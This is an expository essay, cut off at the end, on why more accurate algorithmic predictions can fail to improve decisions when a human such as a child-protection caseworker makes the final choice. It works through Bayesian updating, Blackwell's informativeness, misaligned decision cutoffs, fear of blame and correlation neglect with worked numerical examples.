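# Why good algorithmic predictions do not automatically yield good decisions when a human makes the final choice

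## When a better prediction must improve the decision

Courts, hospitals and many other institutions use algorithms to estimate how likely an outcome is in a particular case, then show the estimate to a person who makes the final choice. The estimate (a 70% risk, for example) is the prediction, and the person is the decision-maker. Economists and statisticians distinguish the accuracy of the prediction from decision quality, which is how well the final choices serve a stated goal. An accurate algorithm can leave decision quality unchanged or even lower it.

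Suppose a child protection caseworker sees a risk score for each report of suspected neglect, considers what the caller said, and decides whether to open an investigation. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have worked this way since 2016 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). If the score forecasts harm more accurately than the caseworker does, her decisions ought to improve once she has it. She also ought to do at least as well as the score would by itself, because she has private information, which is what she knows about the case that never reaches the database.

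Experiments support the first expectation and contradict the second. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which pools many studies of people working with AI, found across 1,955 comparisons that people with AI assistance did better on average than people without it. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI system working alone, people with AI assistance did worse on average than the better of the person alone and the system alone. Knowing what would rule out this second result helps explain how it can happen.

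### Costs and cutoffs

Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, models the caseworker's problem with two states and two actions. The child is in danger or is not, and the caseworker investigates or does not. She can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is an investigation of a family where nothing is the matter, at a cost cFP. A false negative is a child in danger whom nobody visits, at a cost cFN. If p is the probability of danger, investigating costs (1 − p) × cFP on average and doing nothing costs p × cFN. She should investigate when the second figure is larger, which rearranges to

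p > cFP / (cFP + cFN).

The right-hand side is the cutoff. If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless investigation, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and she should investigate at any risk above 20%. If a needless investigation is four times as bad as a missed case, the cutoff is 0.8. This rule is a special case of one that *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out for classification algorithms: given the probability of each state and the loss from each option in each state, choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

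The cutoff depends on a judgement about how bad each error is, which data on past cases cannot supply. The formula also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that among reports with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30 in 100 should turn out to involve danger. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the subject, points out that poorly calibrated classifiers often perform badly with the standard decision rules.

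### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how a probability should change when new evidence arrives. Say that 10 in every 100 reports involve real danger, and that an algorithm flags 80% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the harmless ones. Before seeing a flag, the caseworker should put the risk at 10%. After seeing one, she should put it at

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

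This is the posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account. The numerator is the share of all reports that are both dangerous and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged at all. A report without a flag has a posterior of about 3%. With a cutoff of 20%, the caseworker should therefore investigate the flagged reports and leave the others. Setting the cost of a needless investigation at 1 and of a missed case at 4, the totals for 100 reports are these:

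| Reports | Cost of investigating all of them | Cost of investigating none |
|---|---|---|
| 26 with a flag (8 dangerous) | 18 | 32 |
| 74 without a flag (2 dangerous) | 72 | 8 |
| All 100 together | 90 | 40 |

Without the algorithm, she has to treat all the reports alike, and her best option is to investigate none, at a cost of 40. With it, she chooses the action with the lower cost for each group, for a total cost of 18 + 8 = 26.

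### Why more information cannot hurt, on average

That result does not depend on the particular numbers. Choosing the best action for each group is never worse than choosing one action for everybody, because the same action can still be chosen for every group. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof along these lines, showing that a rational agent never lowers her expected utility by looking at free evidence before she acts. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The gain is zero when the same action is best whatever the evidence shows. For example, if the cutoff for acting is 20%, a flag that raises the estimated risk from 10% to 15% is informative but has no value for the decision, because the best action stays the same.

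Decisions can improve on average and still leave some families worse off. In the example, 18 harmless families are investigated who would not have been without the algorithm. The theorem guarantees only that the gains outweigh such losses.

Good's argument compares having some evidence with having none. Comparing two algorithms takes a stronger result, from the statistician David Blackwell. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) calls one source of evidence more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any pattern of expected losses attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises his theorem, the first source is preferable to every decision-maker who updates by Bayes' rule, whatever her costs and prior beliefs, exactly when the second is a noisy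 copy of it.

Suppose an improved algorithm flags 90% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. If its output is reversed at random one time in eight, it flags 80% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the harmless ones, just as the old algorithm did. A decision maker with the new algorithm could add this noise herself, so she can always do at least as well as she could with the old one, and usually better. In the running example, her cost falls from 26 to 13.

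Many pairs of signals have no such ranking, as Xu notes, and overall accuracy is a poor substitute for one. Consider one algorithm that flags 9 of the 10 dangerous cases along with 18 of the 90 harmless ones, and another that flags only 3 dangerous cases but no harmless ones. The first classifies 81 of 100 reports correctly, the second 93. At the costs above, following the first has a total cost of 22, and following the second 28. If both errors were equally bad, the caseworker would do better with the second. Neither algorithm is a noisy copy of the other. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that with two states, the comparison depends on the two kinds of error, and here each algorithm is better on one of them. So when theorists write that a better prediction must help, "better" has to mean more informative in Blackwell's sense, not just more accurate overall.

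### Three conditions

The guarantee also makes demands on the person. Call whoever builds or deploys the algorithm, and decides who has the last word, the designer. A more informative prediction cannot lower decision quality, as the designer measures it, provided that:

1. the decision-maker shares the designer's goal, and so uses the same cutoff;
2. she combines the prediction correctly with everything else she knows;
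3. she gathers no less evidence of her own than she did before.

The proof uses each of these assumptions. Because she shares the designer's goal, her best choice in each group is also the best by the designer's standard. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, study researchers whose data somebody else will act on, such as a drug company whose trial a regulator judges by a fixed test. They show that Blackwell's guarantee relies on choosing the best action again for each posterior. When another party's rule determines the action, more informative data can make the outcome worse for the researcher.

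They also find that, for rules that depend only on the posterior, more information is always safe if and only if the expected loss, plotted against probability from 0 to 1, is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes above it. The curve is concave for a caseworker who uses the designer's cutoff of 0.2, since her expected loss rises to 0.8 at the cutoff and declines from there. If she instead waits for a risk of 0.4, the loss rises to 1.6 at that cutoff and then drops abruptly to 0.6. This drop makes the curve non-concave, and a sharper prediction can then do harm by moving cases from just above 0.4 to just below it.

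People must combine a prediction correctly with what they already believe, because a wrong posterior can lead to a bad decision even when the cutoff is right. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives a small example. Acting gains 20 in the good state and loses 30 in the bad state, doing nothing yields zero, and the two states start out equally likely. Acting is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of the good state exceeds 3/5. A signal either rules out the good state or raises its probability to 9/16. Someone who updates correctly never acts and ends with zero. Someone who overreacts and takes the probability to be 5/8 acts every time the encouraging signal arrives and loses almost 2 on average each time, so she would be better off without the signal.

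Underreaction is milder, because a person who moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior never does worse than she would with no information. Whitmeyer shows, however, that she can still do worse with a more informative signal than with a less informative one. The three conditions are together sufficient for a better prediction to do no harm. When one of them fails, a better prediction can do harm but does not always.

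Blackwell's comparison applies to all the evidence the decision-maker has when she chooses, so a better prediction can make her decision worse if it leads her to gather less evidence herself. This condition is the easiest to overlook, because her freedom to ignore the prediction seems to protect her. But if a caseworker who has a score no longer calls the child's school, ignoring the score will not give her what she would have learned from the call. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) constructs a medical example with three possible states, in which the advice identifies the severe one perfectly. The decision-maker would have gathered further diagnostic information without the advice, but with it she gathers none, and the value of her decisions falls by about 17.6%. She is still better off once her saved effort is counted, so she has no reason to behave differently.

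### Predicting an outcome and predicting what an action would change

Another kind of failure is separate from the three conditions because it would remain even if the caseworker were taken out of the process. The costs in the cutoff formula assume that an investigation helps when a child is in danger, but a prediction of danger does not show whether it will. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses the term predictive optimization for systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. In one of its examples, a model rates a student as very likely to drop out of school. If the reason is a planned move to another city, an effort to keep the student enrolled will achieve much less than it would for someone who is failing courses. The decision may also change the outcome, as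 when a court sets higher bail because of a high predicted risk of reoffending and thereby makes reoffending more likely. Wang and colleagues found no real application that resembles deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which defenders of prediction cite as a case where a forecast is enough because the choice does not affect the rain. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) writes Y(0) for a person's outcome without the intervention and Y(1) for the outcome with it. Some risk scores estimate Y(0). More commonly, they find, a score predicts the outcome from past records without accounting for who received an intervention. Getting the most out of a limited programme requires ranking people by the expected difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there can be good reasons to serve the people at greatest risk first,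 but that is a choice about goals and should be made explicitly.

### What studies compare

To measure how well a person and an algorithm work together, researchers compare the performance of up to four decision-makers. The human alone decides without the prediction. The algorithm alone applies the designer's cutoff to its own prediction. The assisted human sees the prediction and then chooses. The best possible combination is a hypothetical decision-maker who has both the prediction and the human's private information, combines them by Bayes' rule and applies the designer's cutoff. Researchers have to estimate its performance because nobody observes it directly.

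Suppose that the caseworker alone makes the right choice in 70 cases out of 100, the algorithm alone in 80, and the caseworker with the score in 76, while the best possible combination would reach 86. This is called augmentation, which means that the assisted human does better than the human alone. A county that checked only for augmentation would count the system a success and would miss that the algorithm alone gets four more cases right. Complementarity is a stricter standard that requires the assisted human to beat both the human alone and the algorithm alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) calls this stricter standard synergy and defines it by the probability of a correct final answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the word complementarity and requires the assisted human's expected loss to be smaller than that of the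 human alone and that of the algorithm alone.

A caseworker who met all three conditions would combine the score with her own information in the best possible way. She would do at least as well as she did alone, because she could always disregard the score. She would also do at least as well as the algorithm, because she could always follow the score, and she would do strictly better than it whenever her private information was good enough to improve a decision. The average shortfall in *AutoAnalysis* is therefore hard to blame on inaccurate algorithms. Where participants saw the system's output and had the last word, they could have matched the better performer by copying the system where it was stronger and ignoring it where it was weaker, but on average they did neither well enough.

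## A decision-maker who wants something different

A caseworker who opens an investigation has to make the visits and write the reports himself, a burden the county that runs the hotline does not bear in the same way. He may therefore want stronger evidence of danger than the county does before he acts, even when the two agree on how likely the danger is. Xu models a case in which this difference is the only problem. The caseworker combines all his information correctly and learns as much on his own as he did without the algorithm, but an accurate algorithm can still make his decisions worse.

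### Two cutoffs and the interval between them

In Xu's model, the designer, here the county, first chooses an algorithm, subject to a limit on how informative it can be. For each case, the algorithm produces either a warning or an all-clear. The county and the caseworker both see the result and update their shared prior to an interim posterior. The county then either chooses the action itself or lets the caseworker choose. If the caseworker chooses, he uses a private signal to update the interim posterior to a final posterior, and investigates if it exceeds his cutoff. The county cannot see his signal or base his pay on his choice, but it knows how reliable the signal is and what his cutoff is.

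The disagreement interval is the range of probabilities between the two cutoffs, where one party would investigate and the other would not. Suppose that half of all reports involve real danger and that the county considers a needless investigation and a missed case equally bad, so its cutoff is 0.5. The caseworker's cutoff is 0.7, as if he gave a needless investigation a weight of 7 and a missed case a weight of 3. The disagreement interval then runs from 0.5 to 0.7. His private signal is right 75% of the time, whether or not the case is dangerous.

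Without an algorithm, an alarming signal raises his estimate from 50% to 75%, and a reassuring one lowers it to 25%. Both figures lie outside the interval, so his reluctance does no harm. He makes the same decisions the county would make in his place and is right in 75% of cases.

He now also sees a prediction from an algorithm that is right 60% of the time and whose errors are independent of his. The odds of danger start at 1 to 1. An alarming private signal multiplies them by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a reassuring one divides them by 3. A warning from the algorithm multiplies them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and an all-clear divides them by 1.5. When his own signal is alarming and the algorithm gives an all-clear, the odds are 3/1.5 = 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The county would want an investigation at 67%, but he does not open one. The table gives his posterior probability of danger for each pair of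 signals, with algorithms of increasing accuracy.

| Algorithm is right | Warning, own signal alarming | Warning, own signal reassuring | All-clear, own signal alarming | All-clear, own signal reassuring | His decisions are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 67.5% |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 72.5% |
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 77.5% |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 90% |

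With the three weaker algorithms, he investigates only when both signals point to danger. At 60% accuracy, both signals do so in 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% of dangerous cases and 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% of harmless ones. He is therefore right in 45% of dangerous cases and 90% of harmless ones, an average of 67.5%. The same calculation gives 72.5% and 77.5% in the next two rows. With the 90% algorithm, a warning keeps his estimated probability of danger above 0.7 even when his own signal is reassuring, so he follows the algorithm every time.

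A more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions. Alone, the decision-maker is right 75% of the time, and an algorithm that is right less than about 56% of the time is too weak to change what he does. Just above 56%, his share of correct decisions drops to about 66%, and it returns to 75% only when the algorithm is right 75% of the time. When the algorithm's accuracy is between 75% and 87.5%, he does better than he would alone but worse than the algorithm would without him.

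In 1,000 reports, the 60% algorithm reduces his needless investigations from 125 to 50 but raises his missed cases from 125 to 275. He weights a needless investigation at 7 and a missed case at 3, so his weighted total of errors falls from 1,250 to 1,175. Blackwell's theorem still holds for him. He uses the extra information to get more of what he wants, which is fewer investigations.

### When to leave the choice to the person

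Suppose the algorithm has produced its output and the county must decide whether to give the caseworker an order or let him choose. His private signal can lead to either of two final posteriors. Xu states in Proposition 1 that leaving the choice to him is strictly better if and only if one posterior lies below both cutoffs and the other lies above both.

The proof has three cases, depending on where the two final posteriors lie. If both lie on the same side of his cutoff, he will do the same thing whatever he learns, so the county could order that action without him. If they lie on opposite sides of his cutoff but one falls inside the disagreement interval, the county wants the same action at both. Ordering that action matches his choice at one posterior and improves on it at the other, so the county does worse by leaving the decision to him. In the remaining case, the posteriors lie on opposite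 sides of the whole interval. He then investigates at the higher one and not at the lower, the county agrees with both choices, and any single order would be wrong at one of the posteriors.

His two final posteriors must therefore be further apart than the interval is wide, but that alone is not enough. After a warning from the 80% algorithm, they are 0.57 and 0.92. The gap of 0.35 exceeds the interval's width of 0.2, but 0.57 lies inside the interval. The county should order an investigation after every such warning, because it would then be right 80% of the time, compared with 75% if it let him choose.

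A caseworker with no information of his own would do better here. He would investigate after every warning, because 0.8 exceeds his cutoff, and would be right 80% of the time. A caseworker with a 75% signal drops some cases that the county would pursue. One with a 90% signal drops a case only when his posterior has fallen to 0.31, at which point the county would drop it too, and he is right 90% of the time. Xu's Proposition 3 generalises this: when both parties would otherwise take the action that the designer favours more than the agent does, replacing the agent's weak signal with a moderately informative one can lower the designer's payoff. In the example, this harm occurs when the caseworker's signal is right between about 63% and 80% of the time.

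The county avoids this harm if it can take the decision back, because it then does at least as well as it would by acting on the warning alone. A rule that a person must always decide removes that option, and Xu reads the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act as such a rule. According to Xu's Proposition 9, if the cutoffs differ and neither outcome of the private signal is conclusive, then at some interim posterior compulsory human choice is strictly worse than acting directly on the prediction.

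### Why the most accurate algorithm may not be the best

Even if the county can take the decision back, it would do better to switch the 60% algorithm off. After an all-clear, the interim posterior is 40%, and the caseworker will not investigate regardless of his own signal. The county can order no investigation and be right 60% of the time, or order one and be right 40%. It wants an investigation whenever his signal is alarming, but it cannot order that because it cannot see the signal. Before the algorithm arrived, he acted on that signal himself. This is the situation in Xu's Proposition 10, where, under the same conditions as before, some priors and limits on accuracy make having no algorithm strictly better than having the most informative one available.

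Sometimes it is best to give the decision-maker partial information, rather than all or none. For example, the same caseworker might use an algorithm that flags 40% of dangerous cases and 4% of harmless ones. A flag raises the probability of danger to 91%, so he investigates even if his own signal is reassuring. Without a flag, the probability falls to 38%, and an alarming private signal raises it only to 65%, which is below his cutoff for investigating. He therefore follows the algorithm in every case and is right 68% of the time.

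Suppose the county suppresses half of the flags at random, and he knows it. A flag is as strong as before. An unflagged case now starts at 45%, because the algorithm would have flagged some of these cases, and an alarming private signal raises it to 71%, so he investigates. He now uses his own information again in every unflagged case, and he is right almost 77% of the time, against 75% with no algorithm. The best policy is to keep about 60% of the flags, which makes him right slightly over 77% of the time. If the county could see his signal and use the full algorithm itself, it would be right 78.5% of the time.

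Xu's Proposition 8 locates the best policy in general. Let ρ be the interim posterior from which the private signal that favours the county's preferred action would bring the caseworker exactly to his cutoff. For this caseworker

ρ = (0.25 × 0.7) / (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3) = 0.4375.

A graph can show whether the county should release all the information it has. The graph plots the share of decisions the county can get right, choosing between an order and delegation, against the interim posterior. A straight line joins the points at the two posteriors that the most accurate algorithm produces. If ρ lies between those posteriors and its point is above the line, full information is not the best policy. With the 60% algorithm, the line is at about 63% at ρ, while the county can get 75% there by leaving the choice to him. With the 80% algorithm, the line is at 80%, above the 75% available at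 ρ, so the county should release everything and act on the warnings itself.

When full information is not best, the optimal algorithm makes only one of its two outputs less reliable. If the prior lies above ρ, as in the example, that output is the all-clear. The warnings stay as reliable as possible, so the algorithm has very few false positives and a moderate number of false negatives. If the prior lies below ρ, the warnings are the less reliable output. A developer who knew that a reluctant caseworker would make the final decision would therefore focus on reducing different errors from a developer who cared only about overall accuracy.

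Xu argues that, given these results, we should expect people working with algorithms to perform poorly wherever nobody has dealt with misaligned goals. That claim is stronger than Propositions 9 and 10, which establish that harmful cases exist, not that they are common. If the caseworker's cutoff were 0.6 instead of 0.7, he would do worse with an algorithm than without one only if it were right between about 67% and 75% of the time. The problem disappears at very high accuracy, because people with different cutoffs still agree when the probability is near 0 or 1.

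### When the recommendation itself changes the goal

So far the caseworker has used the same cutoff with and without the algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) drop that assumption in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. They start with a person who shares the designer's goals and suppose that a mistake is worse for him if he made it against advice. For instance, a judge who releases a defendant whom the algorithm recommended jailing may face an outcry if the defendant commits a crime.

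In the caseworker's terms, let Δ be the additional cost to him of leaving a child in danger after the algorithm recommended an investigation. His cutoff following that recommendation becomes

cFP / (cFP + cFN + Δ),

which is lower than before. An additional cost for needless investigations that he opens against advice raises his cutoff in the same way after an all-clear. A recommendation therefore affects him twice over, by changing how likely he thinks the danger is and by changing how likely it has to be before he acts. The designer wants only the change in belief.

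Suppose a caseworker shares the county's cutoff of 0.5 and has the 75% signal. With the 60% algorithm, he should always follow his own signal, and he does so when he has no fear of blame. If blame triples the cost of missing a case after a warning, his cutoff after warnings drops to 1/(1 + 1 + 2) = 0.25. A warning combined with a reassuring private signal gives a posterior of 0.33, so he investigates after every warning, and his share of correct decisions falls from 75% to 67.5%. If blame also triples the cost of investigating needlessly when the algorithm gave no warning, he always follows the algorithm and is right 60% of the time.

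McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the more a person stands to lose by departing from a recommendation, the more often he follows it and the greater the designer's losses. They also prove that a recommendation can be worse than none. In their model, a person who fears blame demands more evidence before departing from the advice than the designer would, so the designer would also make each of the person's departures. If the algorithm recommends the action it would take by itself, the person therefore does at least as well as the algorithm alone, though perhaps worse than he would unaided. Xu's reluctant caseworker can do worse than the algorithm alone, and does with the 80% algorithm. So fear of blame cannot by itself explain why assisted people often do worse than the algorithm they consult.

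McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the extra penalty from loss aversion, so it need not come from an institution. If a person compares each result with what following the advice would have brought, and weighs shortfalls λ times as heavily as gains, they act as if every mistake made against the advice were λ times as bad.

In the model, one remedy is to issue less often the recommendation that people find hardest to overrule, although the proof covers only small penalties for overruling. Another is to withhold a recommendation when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain. If withholding one exposes the person to no blame, some policy always does at least as well as both the person alone and the algorithm alone. This guarantee is weaker than complementarity because it allows a tie. A designer can meet it by either always or never giving a recommendation, whichever works better.

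Replacing recommendations with risk scores leaves the same problem if people read a high score as an instruction. In one of the paper's examples, the true risk is the average of two numbers, one observed by the person and one supplied by the algorithm, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two errors are equally bad. If blame makes a bad outcome after a high score three times as bad for the person, he takes the cautious action whenever the algorithm's number exceeds one half, even when his own is 0. Withholding scores near the middle then improves decisions, even though it removes information, because the person goes back to using his own.

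Fear of blame can also improve decisions. The reluctant caseworker with the 80% algorithm had a cutoff of 0.7. If the county makes missing a case after a warning twice as bad for him, his cutoff after a warning falls from 7/10 to 7/13, or about 0.54. He now investigates at 0.57, as the county wishes, and is right in 80% of cases instead of 77.5%. McLaughlin and Spiess mention this possibility, without developing it, for people whose goals already differ from the designer's. So whether holding people accountable for overrides helps depends on which way they were already leaning.

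### Evidence that blame depends on the advice

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors may be penalized for departing from an algorithm's advice. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 participants judged radiologists being sued for missing an abnormality. Lead author Michael Bernstein says that missing something an AI system correctly found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved. In another experiment, 282 people read about a radiologist who saw no bleeding in a brain scan that an AI system had flagged. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 56.3% when no AI was involved. When the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the flag, the figure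 was 52.9%.

Recording an independent first opinion thus removed the whole penalty without changing the algorithm or the diagnosis. A hospital may find it easier to lower Δ by changing its workflow than by redesigning its software. However, these studies measured what jurors would do in hypothetical cases. They did not test whether radiologists change their decisions in anticipation of jurors' verdicts.

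Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency made Kentucky judges more lenient, even when they already had the risk prediction that the recommendation was based on.

Tennis isolates the cutoff more cleanly, because line officials see no prediction when they make a call. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call and have the camera system Hawk-Eye overturn it in front of the crowd. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares calls before and after the change in 698 men's singles matches. A wrong "in" call is easier to reverse than a wrong "out" call, because the reversal settles the point. After a wrong "out" call, play has already stopped and the umpire must decide whether to replay the point. Officials shifted towards calling balls in. Wrong "in" calls became 8.6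 percentage points more common for balls that landed within 20 mm outside the line, and wrong "out" calls became 4.1 points less common for balls within 20 mm inside it.

Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. After a public reversal, officials' later close calls in the same match shifted away from the type of error just exposed. The mix of errors changed, but Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials became less accurate overall. The value of that change depends on how bad each kind of error is. If both are equally bad, a calculation that includes the change in officials' behaviour justifies spending about 32% more on the system than one that holds their behaviour fixed. If a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call, holding behaviour fixed overstates the system's value.

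### Authority when knowledge takes effort

Xu's caseworker gets his private signal for nothing. In many jobs a person has to work for what he knows, and how hard he works depends on whether he will have the final say. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that must choose one of several projects without knowing at first which is which. An AI system finds out with probability E and picks the organisation's favourite. A person finds out with probability e, which rises with his effort, and picks his own favourite, which gives the organisation a share α of the most it could get. When the AI's choice prevails, the person gets a share β of the most he could get. Whoever lacks authority can still make a suggestion, and the other side accepts it if it has found nothing itself. Setting the organisation's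 best payoff at 1, it can expect

eα + (1 − e)E if the person has authority, and

E + (1 − E)eα if the AI has it.

The person works harder when he has authority. If the AI has authority, his discoveries matter only when the AI fails, so his return on effort is proportional to 1 − E. If he has authority, his discoveries also spare him from accepting the AI's choice, so his return is proportional to 1 − βE, which is at least as large.

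Suppose that E = 0.4 and β = 0.5, and that effort e lowers the decision-maker's payoff by e²/2, on a scale where his own best project is worth 1. He finds out which project that is with probability 0.8 if he has authority and 0.6 if he does not. If his goals are close to the organisation's, with α = 0.9, the organisation gets 0.80 by giving him authority and about 0.72 by giving it to the AI. If α = 0.5, it gets 0.48 by giving him authority and 0.58 by giving it to the AI. The organisation may therefore want a person whose goals are close to its own to decide, even though the AI's goals match its own exactly, because he looks harder when he has authority.

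For the same reason, an organisation may not want a better AI. In the α = 0.9 case, it would get 0.90 with no AI, more than under either arrangement. With the person in charge, an AI would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to be worth having. This example favours the person, because it assumes effort is easy enough that he always finds out when there is no AI, and the general result is more modest. Athey and colleagues show that better AI always helps if the person's goals are far enough from the organisation's, or if his effort responds little to the AI's quality. For cases where neither holds, they describe two kinds of deliberately inferior AI. An "unreliable" AI has authority but fails often enough to keep the person working. An "antagonistic" AI leaves authority with the person but proposes things he dislikes, so that he makes the effort to find an alternative.

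In both this model and Xu's, a worse algorithm can be the better choice, but for different reasons. Xu's county weakens the algorithm so that the caseworker will act on what he already knows, whereas the organisation in Athey and colleagues' model does so to get him to gather information in the first place. If the caseworker's notes remain as detailed as before the algorithm arrived but he investigates fewer cases, Xu's explanation fits better.

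### What the results depend on

Xu assumes that the county knows the caseworker's cutoff and the quality of his private signal. Suppressing half the flags works because an alarming signal raises his estimate for an unflagged case to 71%, just above his cutoff of 70%. If his cutoff is actually 72%, he stops investigating unflagged cases and is right only 59% of the time, compared with 68% if he saw every flag and 75% if he saw none. If it is 60%, showing him every flag would have been better. A county that cannot measure the cutoff closely has good reason to show every flag or not use the algorithm.

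Xu acknowledges that the cutoff is hard to estimate from past decisions, because a caseworker may have dropped a case out of reluctance or because he knew something reassuring. A designer who deals with the same person many times can learn by experiment. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) studies a designer who does not know how far a person's beliefs depart from Bayes' rule and infers it from his choices. Over T rounds, her total loss relative to a designer who knew the bias from the start grows no faster than log log T, which is extremely slow. The result relies on a simple linear model of the bias.

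Suppression also works only if the caseworker understands the policy and keeps taking the flags seriously. Xu leaves open whether people would detect a strategic algorithm and stop trusting it. An agency that deliberately hid warnings about children would also have to justify doing so to people other than its caseworkers.

With only two states and two-valued signals, the results look sharper than they would be in practice. A real caseworker's impressions vary by degree. Some would put him in the disagreement interval and others would not, so decision quality would dip gradually as the algorithm improved instead of dropping from 75% to 66% at a single point. To decide whether to delegate, the county would have to weigh the cases in which his knowledge leads to a choice it endorses against those in which it does not. With three states, such as no danger, neglect and violence, a belief takes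 two numbers to describe, so the disagreement interval becomes a two-dimensional region.

Correct updating is the assumption people are most likely to violate, but violations do not always lead to worse decisions. The reluctant caseworker would be right 75% of the time with the 60% algorithm if he ignored it. Few models allow for both wrong beliefs and misaligned preferences. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), which studies algorithms that direct a person's attention to particular facts of a case, assumes shared goals and leaves the combination to future work.

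A caseworker who underrates the algorithm can make some of the same decisions as one who has a different cutoff. A second caseworker might share the county's cutoff of 0.5 but treat the algorithm, which is right 80% of the time, as if it were right only 70% of the time. When the algorithm gives a warning but his own signal is reassuring, he puts the probability of danger at 44%, although it is really 57%, and like his reluctant colleague he does not investigate. When the algorithm gives an all-clear but his own signal is alarming, he investigates and his colleague does not. Overall, he investigates half of all reports and his colleague about a third. Showing him the algorithm's track record would raise his correct decisions from 75% to 80%, but it would not change the decisions of his colleague, who already knows it.

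## Errors in combining a prediction with one's own knowledge

A caseworker who wants exactly what the county wants can still make poor use of a prediction, because she has to combine it with what she already knows. She may give it too much weight or too little, or overlook that it rests on facts she has already considered. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* separates the benefit of a prediction from the cost of such mistakes in a single identity:

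loss of the human alone − loss of the assisted human = value the prediction adds − penalty for misuse.

The value added is the amount by which the decision-maker's expected loss would fall if she used the prediction perfectly. The penalty is the average distance between her actual decisions and the ones she would reach by Bayes' rule. The identity is easiest to see with squared error, where the best estimate is the average outcome given all the evidence. Outcomes vary around that average whatever she does, and if her estimate differs from it, the square of the difference is added to her expected loss.

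In the earlier example, half of all reports involve danger, the decision-maker's own signal is right 75% of the time, and the algorithm is right 60% of the time. She states a probability of danger for each case, and her loss is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for danger, 0 for none). Alone, she loses 0.188 on average. Perfect use of the algorithm would reduce this to 0.182, an improvement of about 0.006. If she wrongly believes that the algorithm is right 80% of the time, her average loss is 0.213, about 0.032 more than with perfect use. If she treats a case as dangerous when her stated probability exceeds 50%, she will also side with the algorithm whenever it contradicts her own signal, and will be right in 60% of cases instead of 75%.

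An algorithm's accuracy is a poor guide to the value it adds. The same paper gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor's examination detects 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 1% of those who do not. An algorithm performs equally well, and its errors are independent of the doctor's. The probability of disease is only 6.5% after one flag but 83.1% after two. If treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, neither the examination nor the algorithm has any value by itself, because one flag is not enough to justify treatment. Both flag 49% of the people with the disease, so among a million people, treating those flagged twice means treating 490 who are ill and about 100 who are not. Yet the algorithm's overall accuracy is 99.0%, lower than the 99.9% achieved by never diagnosing the disease.

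An algorithm that picks up the same features in an X-ray as a specialist may be very accurate yet add almost nothing to what she knows, although it would help a doctor with less training. The value a prediction adds to what someone already knows can be any multiple of its value alone, including zero. A developer can therefore greatly improve an algorithm's benchmark score by making it better at detecting things the specialist already sees, which may barely help her.

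### Evidence counted twice

The paper's model of this redundancy has a pool of separate clues about each case, some of which the person has and some of which the algorithm uses. Overlap, written λ, is the share of the algorithm's clues that the person already has. If a risk score draws on six facts about a family and the caseworker has already considered four of them, λ is 4/6, or about 0.67.

People make worse decisions when they treat two sources as independent even though both draw on the same evidence, an error called correlation neglect. For example, a caseworker might hear about an earlier complaint from a caller, see a score that is high because of the same complaint, and take the score as confirmation.

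In the model, the person estimates a quantity, such as the severity of a family's problems, and her loss is the squared error. The quality of each source is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let τ0 be the precision of the shared prior, τH that of the person's own information and τA that of the algorithm's prediction, and let T = τ0 + τH + τA. Someone who neglects correlation averages the three sources in proportion to their precisions. Her expected loss is

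1/T + 2λτA/T².

The term 1/T is the loss she would have if the three sources were independent. The rest of her loss comes from overlap among the sources. An error in a shared clue pushes her own estimate and the algorithm's in the same direction, so averaging the two does not cancel it. Some of this extra loss is unavoidable because repeated clues add no new information, and the remainder comes from counting them twice.

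The table gives expected losses when τ0 and τH are both 1 and λ is 0.67. In the last column, the person correctly allows for the overlap.

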